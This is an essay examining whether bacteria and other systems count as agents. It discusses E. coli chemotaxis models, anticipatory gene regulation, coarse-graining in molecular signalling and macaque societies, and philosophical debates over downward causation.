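*E. coli* finds food by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a short time ago. When its flagella turn counter-clockwise, it swims in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing a more or less random direction. The cell can't choose a direction, but it can put off the next tumble while things are improving. The signal passes from receptor to motor as follows:

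1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to receptors in the cell's membrane and make them less active.
2. Active receptors stimulate an enzyme, CheA, which supplies phosphate to a small protein called CheY. When fewer receptors are active, the cell contains less CheY with phosphate attached, or CheY-P.
3. CheY-P drifts through the cell to the flagellar motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. With less CheY-P, the cell tumbles less often and its runs get longer.
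4. Meanwhile, the enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups make receptors more active. When activity is low, CheR outpaces CheB, and activity climbs back to its resting level.

The first three steps take less than a second, while methylation adjusts over seconds to minutes. The methyl groups therefore reflect the concentration from a little earlier and give the cell a short memory.

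A standard model of the receptors, which Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, use for comparison with their own theory, makes this exact. Let a be the fraction of receptors that are active, m the average number of methyl groups per receptor, and L the concentration of the attractant. N, α and I are constants. Then

a = 1 / (1 + exp f)

f = N(−αm + log L + I)

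Suppose that N = 6, α = 2 and the resting activity is 0.30. If the concentration rises by 10 per cent, activity falls at once to about 0.19 and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then rises by about 0.05 groups per receptor, which brings activity back to 0.30. If the concentration then returns to its original value, activity jumps to about 0.43 and the cell tumbles more. The cell responds differently to the same concentration because its recent history is different. Because of the logarithm, a 10 per cent rise has the same effect whether the chemical is scarce or plentiful, at least within the range where the model holds.

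This recovery, which chemotaxis researchers call "adaptation", is different from adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) distinguish sensory adaptation, which keeps the receptors sensitive, from the adaptation of an organism, which keeps variables such as its temperature or acidity within the limits it can survive. Methylation regulates receptor activity, which can be normal even in a starving cell.

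### Optimal for what?

Nakamura and Kobayashi asked how the best possible strategy for climbing a gradient would work if a cell could sense the concentration only through noise. Their cell swims along a line at a constant speed v, and each tumble reverses its direction with probability 1/2. Its direction X is +1 when it swims up the gradient and −1 when it swims down. The best strategy is the one that maximises

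J = E[∫ e^(−γt) v X dt] − C/β

The first term is the expected distance travelled up the gradient, with earlier progress counting for more. C, the cost of control, measures how far the tumbling departs from a constant random rate. The larger β is, the less C matters.

The best strategy needs only one number from the cell's whole history of noisy signals: Z, the probability that it is now swimming down the gradient. The higher Z is, the more often the cell should tumble. A rising signal lowers Z. The passage of time moves Z back towards one half, because the cell may have tumbled and turned since the evidence came in. When Nakamura and Kobayashi rewrote the equation for Z, it had the same form as the receptor model:

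| Optimal strategy | Bacterium | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the probability of swimming down the gradient | a, the fraction of active receptors | Raises the rate of tumbling |
| θ, the log odds of swimming up the gradient | f, the energy difference between inactive and active receptors | Combines the present signal with the memory |
| μ, a term that discounts old evidence | m, the methylation level | Supplies the memory |

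They also compared the theory with earlier measurements of how fast methylation changes at different levels of receptor activity. After they adjusted three parameters, the theoretical curve followed the data well, including a gentle slope at intermediate activity and a steep one near full activity. But their formula puts the resting level at one half whatever the parameters, while the measured curve crosses zero near 0.3. They also treated tumbles as instantaneous, so they could not compare the theory with data on the motor. Horibe and Suzuki describe the chemotactic network as mathematically equivalent to an optimal model, which is more than this comparison supports.

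Even a perfect match with the theory would not show whose goal the network serves. Nakamura and Kobayashi chose J, which rewards distance up the gradient but has no term for food, growth or survival. A cell swimming towards a useless chemical would therefore score as well as one swimming towards sugar, and a robot running the same equations would also match the theory. Their result is good evidence that the network climbs gradients effectively under noise. To say that the climbing is for the sake of the bacterium, we need to know how it is connected with the bacterium's self-maintenance.

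### When metabolism does the steering

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that the connection between metabolism and steering is loose. *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals it could not metabolise and ignored some that it metabolised extensively. Some mutants could metabolise a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Most researchers concluded that metabolism builds the receptors and motors but does not influence steering from moment to moment. If so, a starving cell could stay near an attractant it cannot use, because its steering would not respond to the starvation.

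Later experiments complicated this picture. Adler had found that glycerol, a food for *E. coli*, did not attract it, but Zhulin and colleagues later observed that it did. *E. coli* also moves towards oxygen, and this response depends on the cell using the oxygen. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the cells from moving towards it but not towards other attractants.

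Egbert and colleagues built a simulation to find out how much a metabolism could do without receptors. Each simulated cell turns a material and a source of energy into a catalyst that speeds up the same reaction. The catalyst breaks down over time, so the reaction dies out without fresh supplies. The metabolism affects behaviour only through the chance of tumbling, which is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles often and stays almost in place, while a badly fed one tumbles less and wanders until it finds better supplies.

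Egbert and colleagues placed 100 such cells on a grid in a square 200 units wide and varied what the square contained. The cells gathered around food, but mostly stayed where they were when a second kind of food was available everywhere. In a run with two separate food sources, a chemical added halfway through made one of them unusable, and the cells left that source and stayed at the other. They also moved away from a poison, although they had no sensor for it. In another environment, a cell could use one food only after picking up another compound on the far side of the square, and only the cells that had done so gathered at that food. In the most complicated environment, with two necessary resources and a toxin, the cells collected where the combination let their metabolism run rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

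Egbert and colleagues argued that a cell with metabolism-independent steering would do worse with unfamiliar chemicals, because it would need to evolve a receptor for each one. They imagined two substances that are poisonous separately and nutritious together. A cell steered by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either substance alone, with no special machinery. But they simulated only cells steered by metabolism, so they did not test the comparison. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, later modelled both kinds of steering and found that the basic form of each fails to prolong survival in some situations. A simple switch between them was enough to combine them effectively.

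Of the two kinds of steering, the metabolic kind comes closer to adaptivity, since the cell responds to the state of the process that keeps it going. But Egbert and colleagues say in their 2010 paper that the catalyst need not speed up its own production for the cells to show chemotaxis, and that a much simpler reaction could have captured a large part of the behaviour. Simulated cells whose chemistry maintained nothing could therefore gather at the same spot. As with a guided missile, a cell's behaviour alone couldn't show that the goal was its own. Showing that would take closure, which the simulation only loosely represents, since it supplies the membrane and flagella ready-made. The cells also use no energy to move.

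Real bacteria may have a link similar to the simulated one. Fumarate, a product of normal metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes clockwise rotation more likely. Egbert and colleagues suggested that this could steer cells without the usual signalling proteins, but no one had yet tested this experimentally.

### Warming as a sign of oxygen loss

A cell that steers by its metabolism corrects a problem after the problem has begun to affect it. If the cell could use an earlier change as a sign of a later one, it would have time to prepare. *E. coli* warms up when it enters a mammal's mouth, and the oxygen around it drops later, as it moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) proposed that the bacterium treats the warming as a sign that oxygen will drop.

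To test whether anticipation could evolve in principle, the researchers first simulated networks of genes and proteins evolving in environments where signals came before food. In one hard case, food appeared shortly after either of two signals alone, but not after both together. A network evolved that made its food-harvesting protein at the right times, and only 11 of its 31 links were essential.

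In the experiments on real bacteria, the researchers grew *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the genome. They warmed some cultures from 25°C to 37°C and removed the oxygen from others. The two changes produced similar patterns of gene activity, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). A general stress response is unlikely to explain this similarity, because the response to oxygen loss had a correlation of only 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress and −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light. Warming also reduced the activity of genes for aerobic respiration while the cells still had plenty of oxygen.

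Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the chemistry of the cell simply ties the two responses together by reversing the natural order for an evolving population. Oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. After 42 cycles, in fewer than 100 generations, the population grew more than 50 per cent faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the two responses was 0.19 in the evolved strain, down from 0.53 in its ancestor. At 44 minutes it was 0.06, down from 0.39.

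This rules out a rigid chemical link, and it's hard to see why the link would have weakened so fast if it didn't affect growth. It's less certain that the link evolved because of the journey into the gut, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that another, unknown pattern in the wild might explain it. They also found the reverse effect, in which oxygen loss switched on genes that protect against heat. This can't be preparation for the same journey, since the warming comes first. They suggested that the cell uses each change to confirm where it is.

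Anticipation does not seem to be common everywhere biologists look for it. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a search in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, that covered 203 pairs of growth conditions and found two statistically significant candidates. In the stronger one, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes they would need for gelatin, but the researchers suspected that the cells couldn't tell the two foods apart.

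In the gut, an early switch away from aerobic respiration plausibly helps the cell. In the reversed environment, the same switch harms the cell, and two theories of biological purpose differ on whether the response still has its function. On the selected-effect account, it still has the function of coping with oxygen loss, because that is what it did for the cell's ancestors. On the organisational account, it has no such function in a cell it does not help maintain. The experiment does not show which account is right, but it does show that a response suited to the conditions a cell's ancestors lived in can harm the cell itself.

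### What a lineage can revise

Horibe and Suzuki use the weakening of the link as evidence that the constraint belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and is not fixed by physical law. That seems right, but it was the population that revised the link. Cells that inherited a weaker link grew faster and left more descendants, which could weaken the link across the population without any cell changing its response to warming. If the population went through close to 100 generations in its 42 cycles, most cells divided before experiencing one full cycle and would have had little chance to learn from repetition.

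Tagkopoulos and colleagues call their result "associative learning", which is fair as an analogy. However, a dog that learns to salivate at a bell changes through its own experience, whereas in the bacteria it is the lineage that changes, over generations. A lineage has no membrane or metabolism of its own, and nobody in this debate proposes it as the agent.

Horibe and Suzuki also cite the Dark-fly, a line of fruit flies that researchers in Japan have kept in darkness since 1954. *Genome Features of "Dark-Fly"* (Izutsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) describes the line after 57 years and about 1,400 generations. Over three days, the females produced an average of 42.6 offspring each in constant darkness and 38.6 in constant light. Ordinary flies from the original strain produced about 40 in either condition. The line has evidently changed, but the case is weaker than it sounds.

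Horibe and Suzuki say that the Dark-flies' visual system has regressed and that their light-receptor genes have lost their function. But Izutsu and colleagues report that the flies have eyes, are strongly attracted to light and show no obvious change in form. One of their seven genes for light-sensing proteins has a mutation that removes the last 21 of the protein's 483 amino acids, with unknown effect. The other six have no mutations that alter the protein. The matched lines kept in normal light have died out, as have two of the three original dark lines, so it is very difficult to separate the effects of darkness from those of chance and the flies' poor diet. *Dynamics of Dark-Fly Genome Under Environmental Selections* describes one way round this problem. Researchers mixed Dark-flies with ordinary flies, reared some mixtures in darkness and others in a normal cycle of light and dark, and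 found that selection on the genome depended on the lighting.

A finding by Izutsu and colleagues counts directly against treating a lineage's flexibility as an individual's. Ordinary flies adjust within their lifetimes, becoming more sensitive to light when they grow up in the dark. The Dark-flies' strong attraction to light persisted after 100 generations back in the light. Izutsu and colleagues infer that the Dark-flies have probably lost the ability to adjust this trait. If so, the change in the lineage made individual flies less flexible.

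### Revision within one cell's life

Single cells can anticipate. Some cyanobacteria have an internal clock of interacting proteins. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* explains that single cells photosynthesise by day and step up their nitrogen-fixing machinery just before dark, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would interfere with it. But running an inherited clock is different from revising an expectation. Receptor methylation does change with a cell's experience, though it only resets the level against which the cell compares the next signal, so the cell doesn't learn from it that one kind of event follows another.

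To test for that, an investigator could adapt Pavlov's method to the link between warming and oxygen. Microbiologists can follow one bacterium through many divisions by holding it in a narrow channel and washing away its offspring. The investigator would add a fluorescent marker for the respiration genes and record how each cell responds to warming. Some cells would then go through repeated cycles of warming followed by a rise in oxygen. Others would get the same number of warmings and oxygen changes, but at unrelated times, to control for exposure alone. Finally, the investigator would warm all the cells without changing the oxygen. If only the cells for which oxygen had risen after warming now kept their respiration genes switched on, those cells would have revised the link themselves.

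The investigator would also have to follow every cell, including those that died, to avoid mistaking the survival of some unusual cells for learning. Sequencing the survivors would help rule out new mutations. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* argues that anticipation in bacteria should arise mainly through genetic or epigenetic changes, since bacteria lack neurons. Epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering their sequence, and a cell can pass them on when it divides. A positive result might therefore reflect changes partly in the individual cell and partly in its descendants.

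De la Fuente and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, reported an experiment of this general kind in a much larger single cell, *Amoeba proteus*, which normally moves towards the negative pole of an electric field. After they applied the field with an attractive chemical at the positive pole, many of the amoebae moved towards that pole when only the field was present. This is evidence that an organism without neurons can change its response to a cue through experience. It doesn't show that *E. coli* can do the same, or that the change helped the amoebae survive, since the chemical was no longer at the positive pole.

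## How a system coarse-grains its own states

The flagellar motors of *E. coli* respond to the concentration of CheY-P, regardless of which receptors the signal came from, so this concentration summarises the activity of many receptors for the cell. A biologist could also count the active receptors that are more than an hour old, but that count would be a summary only for the biologist, because nothing in the cell's signalling depends on it.

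An account of internal coarse-graining should include the concentration and exclude the biologist's count. There are two main criteria. Under the first, a coarse-graining belongs to a system if none of the system's dynamical rules depends on the differences the coarse-graining discards. Under the second, some component must estimate the macroscopic variable and change its behaviour accordingly. Neither criterion implies the other, since a component can respond to an average while other components still respond to the details.

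### Molecular rules and the differences they ignore

Cells pass on signals through proteins that bind to and modify one another. Each protein has several sites where another protein can attach or an enzyme can add a phosphate group. Because the sites can be in many combinations of states, a few kinds of protein can form an enormous number of different molecules, which modellers call species.

In *Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems* (2009), Feret, Danos and colleagues looked for a smaller set of variables that follows from the interactions themselves. They described the interactions with rules, each of which specifies a change, such as two proteins binding at particular sites, and the conditions under which it happens. Those conditions include only the sites that the rule "tests", so one rule can stand for many reactions between fully described molecules.

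Their main example was the signalling that begins when epidermal growth factor (EGF) binds to its receptor on a cell. The protein SOS can then join the receptor by attaching to another protein, GRB2, which is bound to the receptor either directly or through a third protein, SHC. A laboratory technique might distinguish these two arrangements, but the difference has no effect on the signalling if no interaction in the cell depends on it.

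A made-up protein with ten sites shows how much this can simplify a description. Each site is either on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 species. Suppose that site i switches on at rate aᵢ and off at rate bᵢ, whatever the states of the other nine. Twenty rules are then enough, two for each site. They stand for 10,240 reactions, because each switch can happen with the other nine sites in any of 512 combinations. Let xᵢ be the fraction of proteins with site i on. Then

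xᵢ′ = aᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − bᵢxᵢ

The equation for each site doesn't include the frequency at any other site, so ten frequencies replace 1,024 concentrations. For example, if aᵢ = 3 and bᵢ = 1, xᵢ settles at 3/4 regardless of the other frequencies.

Suppose two test tubes each hold many copies of this protein. In the first, half of the proteins have all ten sites on and the other half have all ten off. In the second, each site is on or off at random. A chemist could tell the tubes apart, because every site is on in half of the proteins in the first tube but in only about one in a thousand in the second. The ten frequencies leave out this difference, since each xᵢ starts at one half in both tubes. Each xᵢ also follows the same course afterwards, because no rule depends on the difference.

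Harmer, Danos and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsic information carriers in combinatorial dynamical systems*, analysed a similar protein that binds a different partner at each of n sites. Counting the partners too, the number of variables falls from 2ⁿ + n to 3n, or from 1,034 to 30 when n is ten.

The description needs more variables when sites depend on one another. If site 1 of the ten-site protein switched faster whenever site 2 was on, we would also need to know how often both were on together, making eleven numbers in total. If the rates at every site depended on all the other sites, we would need the full list of species.

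Feret and colleagues wrote a procedure that finds such dependencies by inspecting the rules, without running a simulation. If a rule tests one site and changes another on the same protein, the procedure keeps the two sites together. It also follows dependencies across the bonds between proteins. It produces a set of partly specified molecules, called "fragments". The average concentration of each fragment changes at a rate that depends only on other fragments. The reduction is exact, so running the full model and then grouping the species gives the same concentrations as grouping them first and running the smaller model.

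Feret (2010), in a talk also called *Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems*, worked through a protein with three sites. Each site is either unmodified (u) or carries a phosphate (p), and the outer two can change only after the middle one has. Let kc, kl and kr be the rate constants for the middle, left and right sites, and let [upu] be the concentration of proteins with only the middle site changed. Then

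[upu]′ = kc[uuu] − kl[upu] − kr[upu]

[upp]′ = kr[upu] − kl[upp]

When we add the two equations, the terms for the right site cancel:

([upu] + [upp])′ = kc[uuu] − kl([upu] + [upp])

The sum is the concentration of a fragment that leaves the right site unspecified. We can therefore follow the left site without knowing anything about the right one, and vice versa.

However, these fragments do not determine how many proteins have both outer sites changed. Suppose all three rate constants are 1 and every protein starts out unmodified. At time 1, the middle site has changed in 63 per cent of the proteins, the left site in 26 per cent and the right site in 26 per cent. If the outer sites were statistically independent among proteins whose middle site has changed, both would have changed in about 11 per cent of all proteins. The actual figure is 13 per cent, because a protein whose left site has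 changed probably had its middle site change early, which also gave the right site more time to change. An observer could detect this correlation, but no rule depends on it.

Harmer and colleagues published counts for four models of real signalling systems:

| Model | Rules | Species | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early EGF signalling | 39 | 356 | 38 |
| Insulin and EGF signalling | 76 | 2,899 | 208 |
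| Insulin and EGF signalling, with some dependencies removed | 74 | 2,899 | 88 |
| A larger part of EGF signalling | 69 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10⁵ |

Feret and colleagues had given the same counts for early EGF signalling. Their version of the largest model had 66 rules, about 10¹⁹ species and about 180,000 fragments. A computer can handle 180,000 variables, but nobody could write out an equation for each of 10¹⁹ species.

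These equations describe averages, and a set of fragments that is good enough for averages may not capture the random fluctuations that matter when a cell has only a few copies of a molecule. *Stochastic fragments* (Feret, Koeppl and Petrov, 2013) proposes a framework for reducing the random dynamics as well.

This work defines "internal" precisely, but the definition also covers many systems that aren't agents. The ten-site protein has internal variables in this sense. So does the box of four molecules, because the probabilities for the next count depend only on the present one. In the test tubes, each protein switches its sites at the same rates however many other proteins have theirs on, so no protein responds to the frequencies xᵢ. The frequencies are a self-contained description of the proteins, but they don't constrain them. If Horibe and Suzuki want a macroscopic variable that restricts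 what the parts do next, they need more than rules that ignore some details.

### Fights, signals and power among macaques

Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, describes a system whose components do respond to a summary of their own behaviour. Jessica Flack works at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, and her main example is a well-studied society of macaques. She calls coarse-graining by the system itself "endogenous". Among the macaques it works as follows:

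1. Two monkeys fight from time to time. Experience and allies influence the outcome as well as body size, so the monkeys have to fight to find out which of them usually wins.
2. When one monkey perceives that it is much the weaker, it starts giving the other a subordination signal. It does this in peaceful moments, which makes the receiver less likely to take the signal as submission in one particular fight. The signal summarises the history of fights between the two.
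3. The signals that all the monkeys give one another form a network. A monkey's power is the degree to which the group agrees that it can win fights. Monkeys seem to keep rough track of how many signals they have received and from whom, and Flack takes them to estimate their own power from this. The power scores of all the monkeys together make up the distribution of power, which summarises the network.
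4. The monkeys adjust their behaviour to these summaries. A monkey that has given the signal spends more time near the receiver, which now tolerates it better around food and other resources. When a few monkeys have far more power than the rest, they can break up other monkeys' fights, because nobody challenges them.

Fights continue after the signal, though less often, so the relationship can still reverse.

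Flack suggests two advantages of summarising. Once a monkey has given the signal, it may no longer need to remember each fight, although Flack adds that nobody yet knows exactly how this works. A summary also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one monkey wins 70 per cent of its fights against another. Someone who judged by a single fight would pick the wrong monkey as the stronger 30 per cent of the time, compared with only about 10 per cent for someone who went by the majority of nine fights.

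The second advantage depends on a separation of timescales. If the balance between the two monkeys shifted after every few fights, a majority of nine would describe a relationship that no longer existed. Flack therefore requires the macroscopic variable to change slowly compared with both the behaviour that produces it and the time a component takes to estimate it. The macaque group has many fights an hour, and a given individual fights on a scale of hours, but the signalling network and the distribution of power change much more slowly.

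Flack's weaker notion, apparent downward causation, requires only that some components adjust to estimates of a macroscopic variable. Among the macaques, the distribution of power has to change more slowly than the fights, and at least one monkey has to use an estimate of it to predict what an interaction will cost and behave accordingly. The estimate can be wrong, and the other monkeys can disagree with it. The stronger notion, effective downward causation, has five conditions:

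1. The macroscopic variable changes slowly and helps to predict the future state of the system.
2. Small disturbances do not alter it much.
3. Nearly all components use estimates of it when they make decisions.
4. The components largely agree in their estimates.
5. As the estimates converge, the variable and the behaviour of the components carry more information about each other.

The components do not have to respond in the same way. Two monkeys might agree about who is powerful and still behave differently, and Flack expects a group in which everyone followed the same strategy to be more easily disrupted. She adds that for a new level of organisation to arise, the components must rely more on the summary than on the details, and their estimates must be close enough to a perfectly informed observer's to be useful for prediction.

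The article summarises earlier studies of the macaques and reports no new measurements. It doesn't quantify how closely the monkeys' estimates agree, or how much information the distribution of power carries about their fighting ability. Flack says the group begins to show effective downward causation "when/if" her conditions hold. The evidence for the simpler case of two monkeys seems stronger, since the signal nearly always goes one way and both animals behave differently after it. But a signal between two monkeys summarises only their own history. A macroscopic variable of the whole group would require evidence that monkeys respond to the distribution of power, which the article mostly asserts without demonstrating.

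Flack also expects real systems to produce imperfect summaries, because their components make errors and have limited data. Power reflects fighting ability only loosely, as a share price does a company's value, and both depend partly on what the other participants think. She proposes measuring how far a group constructs such a variable by how much information the variable shares with the components' behaviour, after accounting for the state of the environment. A variable that changes slowly enough can guide behaviour for a long time even if it summarises the facts badly, as social institutions sometimes do.

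Flack's account brings internal coarse-graining closer to what Horibe and Suzuki need than the molecular work does, because the summary affects what the components do. Flack doubts whether the molecular work bears on downward causation at all. Whether adjusting to an estimate counts as causation by the whole is a separate question, and Flack attributes the causation to the components. But responding to a summary is not enough for agency either. The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, an average over countless molecules, and so turns the heater on or off. The motors of *E. coli* respond to an average in much the same way, so something else must distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat, such as the fact that it builds and maintains its own motors.

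### Good compression without use

A variable can also summarise a system very well even though nothing in the system responds to it. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, makes it possible to say how good a summary is. The idea is to keep as little as possible about the detailed state X while keeping as much as possible of what helps to predict some other quantity, Y. The best summary V is the one that minimises

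I(X; V) − β I(V; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. The first term measures how much detail the summary keeps, and the second measures how useful the summary is for prediction. The number β sets how much detail we are willing to keep for a better prediction.

Take the box of four molecules again, with one random molecule crossing at each tick. Let X be the full list of positions, with all sixteen lists equally likely, and let Y be the number of molecules on the left after the next tick. Four possible summaries then compare as follows:

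| Summary V | Detail kept, I(X; V) | Predictive value, I(V; Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 4.00 bits | 1.25 bits |
| The number on the left | 2.03 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Whether that number is odd or even | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Whether the left half has a majority | 0.90 bits | 0.32 bits |

The number of molecules on the left predicts as well as the full list with about half the information, so the list is never the better choice. Recording only whether that number is odd or even also does well, because exactly one molecule crosses at each tick and an even number always becomes odd. Lower scores are better. Odd-or-even is the best of the four at β = 2, scoring −1.00 against −0.47 for the number, but the number is best at β = 10, scoring −10.47 against −9.00 for odd-or-even.

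Whether the number of molecules on the left is odd or even doesn't affect any molecule's chance of crossing. Odd-or-even scores highly because of how the box works, but the score shows only that this summary would help someone predict the next count. The observer also chooses what to predict and how much to care about it, and these choices can change which summary scores best.

The distribution of power among the macaques could score well for the same reason. It might predict how two monkeys will treat each other even if each responds only to the fights and signals they have exchanged. To find out whether monkeys use the distribution itself, a researcher could look for pairs whose own relationship has stayed the same while the rest of the group has begun to signal more to one of them. If the other monkey then treats its partner differently, it is using information from outside the pair. The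 researcher would still have to check that it had not simply watched its partner win a few fights. To show that a component uses a summary, a researcher has to find that its behaviour changes after a change in the summary or in its estimate of the summary. A measure of compression can suggest which summaries to test this way.

### The scientist's choices

A sceptic can object that scientists still do the coarse-graining, but at an earlier stage. Feret and colleagues' procedure starts from rules that modellers write. Flack treats individual monkeys as the components and power as the variable that matters. If different rules or components would have produced different macroscopic variables, it seems misleading to call those variables the system's own.

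The molecular work itself provides good evidence for this objection. Harmer and colleagues removed some of the dependencies from the rules for how proteins separate in the combined model of insulin and EGF signalling. The model still had 2,899 species, but the number of fragments fell from 208 to 88. Modellers often have to guess at such dependencies. *Combinatorial Complexity and Compositional Drift in Protein Interaction Networks* (Deeds, Krivine and colleagues, 2012) simulates part of yeast's protein network on the assumption that the sites on each protein bind independently. The paper calls this a useful "what-if" scenario and adopts it because nobody had systematic data on how the sites affect one another. Fragments derived from an assumption like this may reflect gaps in biologists' knowledge as much as the behaviour of the proteins.

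Some of the dependence on wording is easy to remove. Under one rule in the EGF model, EGF binds to a receptor only if the site where receptors pair up is free. But receptors in that model never pair up before binding EGF, so the condition makes no difference. Feret and colleagues' procedure detects and deletes such redundant conditions before searching for fragments.

The better reply is that the modeller chooses which coarse-graining to test, but the rules are claims about molecules that experiments can show to be false. A modeller who leaves a site out of a rule is claiming that the site makes no difference to that interaction. To check this, an experimenter can prepare two samples, like the two test tubes, with the same site frequencies but different combinations of sites, and measure the frequencies over time. If the frequencies diverge, at least one rule is wrong, and the ten frequencies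 are not a self-contained description of the protein.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Harmer and colleagues point out that the fragments also depend on which quantities one wants to follow. If protein A's binding depends on protein B, but B's binding does not depend on A, a modeller who follows only B can leave out A. This changes the set of variables without changing the system. They answer that the system itself does the observing, as when a receptor picks up a signal, and that an outside observer belongs in the model only if the model includes rules for how the observer interacts with the system.

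That works when the system has a receptor or some other component whose response determines which variable matters. The ten-site protein has no such component. Its ten frequencies are all objective features of the dynamics, but nothing about the protein makes one more important than the others, so one can choose to follow any of them. For a bacterium, one could try to single out the variables that help keep it alive. But internal coarse-graining would then depend on the theory of self-maintenance, so it could not serve as an independent test of which systems are agents.

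## Whether a whole can act on its parts

Horibe and Suzuki require an agent's macroscopic variables to restrict what its parts do next, which is a form of downward causation. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term in 1974 for the principle that processes at a lower level of a hierarchy conform to the laws of a higher level. One of his examples was a termite's jaw, whose hinges and muscles fit the laws of levers. Chemistry explains how each protein in the jaw holds together, but not why the jaw has those proteins in that arrangement. Campbell explained the arrangement by natural selection, since termites with better jaws left more offspring.

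In Campbell's example, whole termites affect the proteins of their descendants. The later debate has mostly concerned the stricter claim that a whole affects its own parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of this claim, called it reflexive downward causation. A stone that breaks a window moves the window's molecules, which are not parts of the stone, and hardly anyone finds that puzzling.

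In 2000, Claus Emmeche, Simo Køppe and Frederik Stjernfelt distinguished strong, medium and weak versions of downward causation. A convection roll in a heated liquid illustrates the differences. On the strong version, the roll is a cause in its own right and makes the liquid move in ways that the laws governing its parts would not produce. On the medium version, those laws allow several motions, and the existing roll determines which one occurs. A bit of liquid could turn either way, but it turns clockwise because the roll already does. On the weak version, the roll is only a pattern towards which the motion of the parts tends.

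Emmeche and colleagues rejected the strong version because it conflicts with the principle that higher levels do not violate lower-level laws. The weak version is hard to deny, but it is a very modest claim. The two-mode model of convection satisfies it simply by returning to its old state after a small push. Horibe and Suzuki's claim is closest to the medium version.

They also cite Haken's slaving principle, according to which a slow order parameter determines what the fast modes do. Schmietendorf takes up the philosopher Achim Stephan's distinction between two readings of this principle. On the descriptive reading, a few variables are enough to represent the system's large-scale behaviour. On the causal reading, whatever the order parameter represents determines how the system's constituents behave. Stephan held that the descriptive reading does not establish the causal one without further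 argument.

The two-mode equations give another reason for caution. The slow and fast amplitudes both describe patterns that extend through the liquid, so the equations show one pattern affecting another rather than a pattern affecting the molecules that make it up.

### Kim's two objections

Kim's circularity objection applies to cases such as a vortex, which the neuroscientist Roger Sperry used to illustrate downward causation. Sperry held that the circling water molecules give rise to the vortex, while the vortex makes the molecules circle. The objection runs as follows:

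1. The motion of the molecules causes the vortex.
2. At the same time, the vortex causes the motion of the molecules.
3. If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.
4. Therefore, the motion of the molecules causes itself.

One solution is to say that the molecules make up the vortex, as bricks make up a wall, but don't cause it. Another is to say that the vortex affects how the molecules move a moment later. Horibe and Suzuki can use the second, since they are concerned with what the parts do next.

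The exclusion objection is harder to avoid because it also applies to later effects. Suppose a macroscopic state M causes a later macroscopic state M*. Let P and P* be the microscopic states on which M and M* supervene.

1. M* depends on P*, so M can cause M* only by causing P*.
2. P is already enough to cause P*.
3. An event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, except in coincidences such as two bullets hitting a target at once.
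4. Therefore, M does no work in causing P* or M*.

In the box of four molecules, let M be the state with all four on the left. At the next tick, one of them has to cross. The list "left, left, left, left" is enough to guarantee this. The count also seems to cause the crossing, but it only summarises the list.

If this reasoning applies to convection cells and minds, it seems to apply to hearts and enzymes too. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, describe the further danger that, if every level of nature has a smaller one beneath it, causal power would drain downwards and nothing would cause anything. Kim replied that physics has a bottom level of fundamental particles. He also took the microscopic base of a whole to include the relations among its parts, so an arrangement of muscle cells can pump blood even though no single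 cell can. But on his view the heart adds nothing to what the arranged cells contribute.

### Later effects and gaps in the laws

The philosopher Mark Bedau accepts that microscopic causes are sufficient but argues that wholes can still affect their parts. He calls a macroscopic property weakly emergent if we can explain it from earlier microscopic facts, but only by working through the interactions step by step.

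The Game of Life, a simple computer model, illustrates the idea with a grid of squares, each either on or off. Each square's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. One pattern of five "on" squares, the glider, moves diagonally by one square every four steps. As it moves, it turns on squares that then become part of it, so the glider affects its own later parts. But applying the rule to every square gives the same result without mentioning a glider.

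This answers both of Kim's objections. The glider affects its later parts but not its present ones, so the causation is not circular. Its influence is the combined influence of its squares, so it does not compete with theirs. Schmietendorf thinks slaving can also count as a reducible form of downward causation in Bedau's sense, as long as the full microscopic explanation has no shortcut. The order parameter equations do not count as a shortcut because they leave out most of the detail.

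On Bedau's account, downward causation is philosophically acceptable but also very common. It occurs wherever a pattern lasts long enough to affect what its parts do later, as in a pan of hot liquid, so Horibe and Suzuki cannot use it to distinguish agents from other self-organising systems.

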